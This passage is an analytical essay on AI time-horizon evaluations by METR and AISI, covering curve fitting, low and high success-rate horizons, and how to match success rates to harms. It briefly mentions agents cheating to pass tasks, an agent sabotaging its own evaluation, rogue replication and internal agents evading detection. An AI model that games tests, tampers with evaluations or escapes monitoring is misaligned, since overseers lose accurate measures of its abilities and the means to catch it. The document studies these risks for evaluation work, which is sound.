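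The curve can also fit the results poorly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from the end of 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures pulled the curve down. The post counts only six tasks in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and only 14 between one and four hours, where all the progress of 2025 took place. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same exponential growth over time. Another reader repeated the analysis without assuming a particular curve and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. The choice of curve therefore doesn't much affect the rate of progress, though it does affect the horizon at a very low or very high success rate.

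### Why METR does not report 99%

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to faulty tasks and to choices in the analysis. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons anyway, because those two have grown at similar rates.

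In a later post for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of mistakes in how they were written, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Kwa also warned against treating the published horizons as separate measurements. The curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom independently. Doing better on the hard tasks that an agent completes 20% of the time can therefore lower its 80% horizon.

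A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The careless failures had flattened the original curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

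METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by checking how well each predicted results on held-out tasks. The most accurate method gave every agent the same slope. If all agents do share a slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so publishing both adds no information about a particular agent beyond what either one gives.

### One agent at 10% and 1%

Low success rates have received much less attention than 99%, but the published figures allow a rough extrapolation. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and about 30 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.4 times the second, so:

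β = ln 4 / ln 5.4 = 0.822

10% horizon = 2.7 hours × 9^(1/0.822) ≈ 39 hours

1% horizon = 2.7 hours × 99^(1/0.822) ≈ 720 hours

By this calculation, the agent would succeed once in a hundred attempts at a task that takes a skilled person more than four months of full-time work. METR did not calculate this itself. No task in its set is longer than 30 hours, so both results are extrapolations, and other curves give very different answers.

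| Curve | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 10% horizon | 1% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 30 minutes | 2.7 hours | 39 hours | 720 hours |
| Weibull curve through the same two points (κ = 0.67) | 30 minutes | 2.7 hours | 16 hours | 45 hours |
| Constant hazard rate (Ord's first model) | 52 minutes | 2.7 hours | 9 hours | 18 hours |

The first two curves agree exactly on both published horizons but differ by a factor of 16 at 1%. A Cauchy curve, which METR also tried because it allows for more surprises at the extremes, can pass through the same two points. It gives 117 hours at 10% and tens of trillions of years at 1%. The last figure is implausible, but it shows how little the two published horizons constrain estimates for rare successes.

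Even if the curve stays logistic, small differences in the 80% horizon have a large effect on the 1% horizon. If the 80% horizon were 27 minutes instead of 30, the curve would put the 1% horizon at about 1,000 hours. At 33 minutes, it would be about 530 hours. Becoming more reliable on short tasks would therefore make the agent look less capable of occasional success on long ones, which makes no sense as a description of its abilities.

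The figure of 720 hours is probably much too high. METR's fits at the time contained a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that made every curve slightly too flat. Failures on very easy tasks and errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If a task labelled as 20 hours really takes five, an agent that completes it appears to have managed a long task.

METR estimated the size of that last effect for Opus 4.6 but cautioned that the correction is very uncertain. The correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Extending the curve to a 1% success rate gives about 27,000 hours before the correction and 2,900 hours after it, a drop of about 90%, which is much larger than the change at 50% or 80%.

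Direct evidence is scarce. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier checkpoint two software projects, a program for stargazers and a text adventure game, that it thought would take a person more than 20 hours. The two versions made five attempts at each project between them, and all ten failed. The table's three curves give success rates of 16%, 7% and 0.6% at 20 hours. At those rates, ten independent attempts would all fail 17%, 49% and 94% of the time, so the ten failures don't rule out any of the curves.

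### What measuring the low end would take

The low end of the curve matters most for harms that need only one success, and researchers have measured it least. Kwa and colleagues explained that measuring a horizon at any success rate requires many tasks of about the right length, on which the agent actually succeeds at about that rate. For low success rates, the tasks have to be long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

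The number of attempts is also too small. Six runs on each of the 31 long tasks make 186 runs, and an agent with a 1% success rate would succeed in fewer than two of them on average. Showing that the rate on one task is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. At the agent rate used earlier for Ord's formula, a 40-hour task costs $400 per attempt, so 300 attempts would cost $120,000. Measuring a hundred such tasks would be very expensive, but an AI company could easily afford to test two or three that resemble a specific harm.

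Faulty tasks also distort horizons at low success rates, but in the opposite direction, making them too long. If an agent can pass 2% of long tasks by cheating, its measured success rate never falls below 2%, so its 1% horizon comes out as infinite. Cheating already kept METR from making a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon. At 1%, one undetected cheat in a hundred runs would be enough to distort the result.

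Even a perfectly measured time horizon at a low success rate would need careful interpretation. An agent's successes tend to be concentrated on certain tasks, so a 10% success rate on 39-hour tasks could mean that it always completes a tenth of them and never completes the rest, however often it tries.

### The composite agent

One of METR's calculations captures some of the effect of having many tries. In the METR assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the researchers wanted to know how long a horizon their tasks could legitimately measure, so they imagined a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its 50% horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks they suspected of being faulty, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself.

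METR calls the composite's horizon "significantly biased upward" because the composite uses the luckiest agent for each task, chosen after seeing the results. Suppose ten equally good agents each have a 30% chance of completing a task and each try it eight times. The best of the ten will have an observed success rate of about 56% on average, purely by luck. Some of the composite's successes may also have involved cheating. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent that came close to the composite with only one attempt per task.

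This is a good reason not to use the composite to judge an agent that gets one attempt. It is a weaker objection when an attacker can try many times, tell clearly which attempts worked, and discard the rest. On a task with a 30% success rate, such an attacker is almost certain to succeed within 20 tries, even if the success is due to luck.

The composite still doesn't measure what that attacker could do. Cheating that fools a test usually gains nothing against a real target, so the 10 hours may be too high. But the composite uses the best agent's success rate on each task, not whether any agent ever succeeded, so it could also be too low. If the best agent completed a task in one run out of eight, the composite counts a 12.5% success rate, but someone who made 25 independent attempts at that rate would have a 96% chance of completing the task at least once.

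### The rates that evaluators use

METR's risk assessments have relied on the 50% and 80% horizons together. For the November 2025 assessment, METR extrapolated OpenAI's progress and took a value near the top of the range of results, a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It raised this to an upper bound of 20 hours to allow for other ways of extrapolating. It concluded that agents would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game from playing it. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

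The dangers in that assessment mostly require reliability. One was an AI system speeding up AI research more than tenfold. According to METR, this would need close to full automation of engineering, because checking and correcting code takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it. The other was rogue replication, which agents would have to sustain. METR also argued that sophisticated sabotage of its tests was less likely because the 80% horizon was probably below two hours. Many clumsy failures would expose an agent tampering with its own evaluation, so a high success rate makes sense there too.

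The assessment left out misuse by people and biological and chemical weapons, which include many of the harms that need only one success. For those, the 20-hour bound would be less reassuring. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is 1, and the logistic curve gives an agent with a 20-hour horizon an 11% chance of completing a month-long task of 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the task length when they warned about possible catastrophic harm. The 11% is an extrapolation with all the weaknesses described above, so it doesn't show that METR underestimated any risk, but it does show that a judgement about a danger that requires reliability can't simply be applied to one that doesn't.

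The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a different rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where the main measure is an 80% horizon for cybersecurity tasks. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI doesn't explain why it chose 80%. It says it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models and to prevent the strongest ones from scoring so highly that no horizon can be calculated. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

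AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. For an attacker with money to spend, the 80% threshold understates it further. The threshold doesn't matter much for the trend, which is what AISI mainly wanted to measure. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80%.

The same post uses a much looser convention for AISI's simulated network attacks, where "Cooling Tower" counted as completed with 3 successes in 10 attempts. By the 80% standard, no model in that post had completed either simulation. AISI's RepliBench tests used another convention, pass@10.

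Other researchers also count any success, as RedTeamCUA did for its main results. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD in effect did the same, since one run out of about a thousand was enough for its most serious flaw to count as found. That discovery would not count under a 50% rule, because the model failed almost every time. Counting any success suits a search for flaws because somebody can confirm the result and publish a repair.

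In METR's own tests, Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task. A user could often have bought ten attempts for less than the expert's fee. They also note that keeping the best of several attempts improves performance substantially on some of the tasks, and that the published horizons were measured with little use of such methods.

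### Matching the rate to the harm

For a harm that someone can attempt repeatedly, the relevant success rate follows from the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an even chance of at least one success in k attempts requires a per-attempt success rate of:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k) ≈ 0.69 / k

An attacker with $10,000 can make 25 attempts at $400 each, so the time horizon should use a success rate of 2.7%. With a budget of $1 million, the rate should be about 0.03%.

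Defenders can change which success rate is relevant. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently stopped, the relevant rate is about 10%, however large the attacker's budget.

| Harm | What sets the success rate | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that an attacker can retry unnoticed | Number of affordable attempts | 25 attempts | 2.7% per attempt |
| Event that an attacker can retry until defenders stop him | Chance that an attempt ends the series | 10% | 10% per attempt |
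| Event that allows only one attempt | Risk that people are willing to accept | 1% | 1% |
| Maintained state | How long it has to last | One year | 99.81% per day |

In the third row, a 1% chance of catastrophe may already be too high for the victims, even from a single attempt. A careful attacker would wait for a more reliable agent, but not every attacker is careful. An evaluator who reports only the 50% horizon is assuming that attackers will wait for better odds.

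A time horizon cannot measure the reliability in the last row. On METR's logistic curve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would complete 99.81% of tasks that take a person about five seconds. Even an accurate figure would be the wrong measure for a hidden operation, which survives ordinary failures that its agents can notice and retry. A better test would let agents run something for weeks and record the errors they could not recover from. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the related question of whether a company's internal agents "could get away with serious harm without being caught". The answer depends on monitoring as much as on task length.

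The choice of success rate could change the date of a warning by more than a year. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continues and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps the shape it has for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, agents will reach any given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reach it at 50%. They will reach it at 10% about 7 months before they reach it at 50% under a constant hazard rate, or about 16 months before under the logistic curve. Safeguards that a company schedules by the 80% horizon could therefore arrive one and a half to two years after agents begin to succeed one time in ten.

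### Objections to using several rates

The extrapolation is weak, and publishing a weak estimate can do more harm than publishing none if people mistake it for a measurement. METR has been reluctant to publish a 99% horizon for this reason, and the same caution should apply to a 1% horizon. The 50% horizon is easier to measure because a hundred attempts at a task with a 50% success rate estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points. When the success rate is 1%, a hundred attempts often produce no successes.

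The type of task may matter more than the success rate. Lowering the success rate from 50% to 10% on the logistic curve makes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon 14 times longer, while horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An evaluator worried about a particular harm may therefore learn more from testing the right kind of task at 50% than from testing software tasks at 1%.

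The most practical objection to using several success rates is that people can pick the convenient one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at the time, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly ahead at 80%, with a horizon of 30 minutes, but far behind at 50%. A company could quote the 50% horizon to investors to look advanced and the 80% horizon to regulators. A campaigner could extend the curve to a 1% success rate and announce a horizon of about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

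Using only the 50% horizon would not remove this freedom, because 50% favours some conclusions too. It makes agents look less dangerous where one success is enough and more dangerous where they have to keep succeeding. Evaluators already have other ways to reach a convenient figure, such as how they treat cheating and which tasks they include. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

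A better protection is to choose the rate before testing and derive it from the harm, as in the table above. The derivation still depends on guesses about budgets and detection, and someone could adjust those instead, just as Brooker complained that sellers can choose k. But people can argue about whether an attacker would make 25 attempts, which they can't do with a bare preference for 2.7%. Publishing the number of successes and attempts on every task also helps readers work out the rate that concerns them.

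Even the 50% horizons of the strongest models of 2026 are too long for the tests to support, since METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A 10% horizon for such a model, which is longer still, would rest entirely on the assumed curve. The 80% horizon is shorter and so easier to measure, which may be the best practical argument for AISI's choice, but that doesn't make it the right number for a leak or a deletion. Evaluators would probably learn more about those harms by giving an agent several hundred attempts at two or three long, realistic tasks, with the defences a real target would have, and reporting how often it succeeded.
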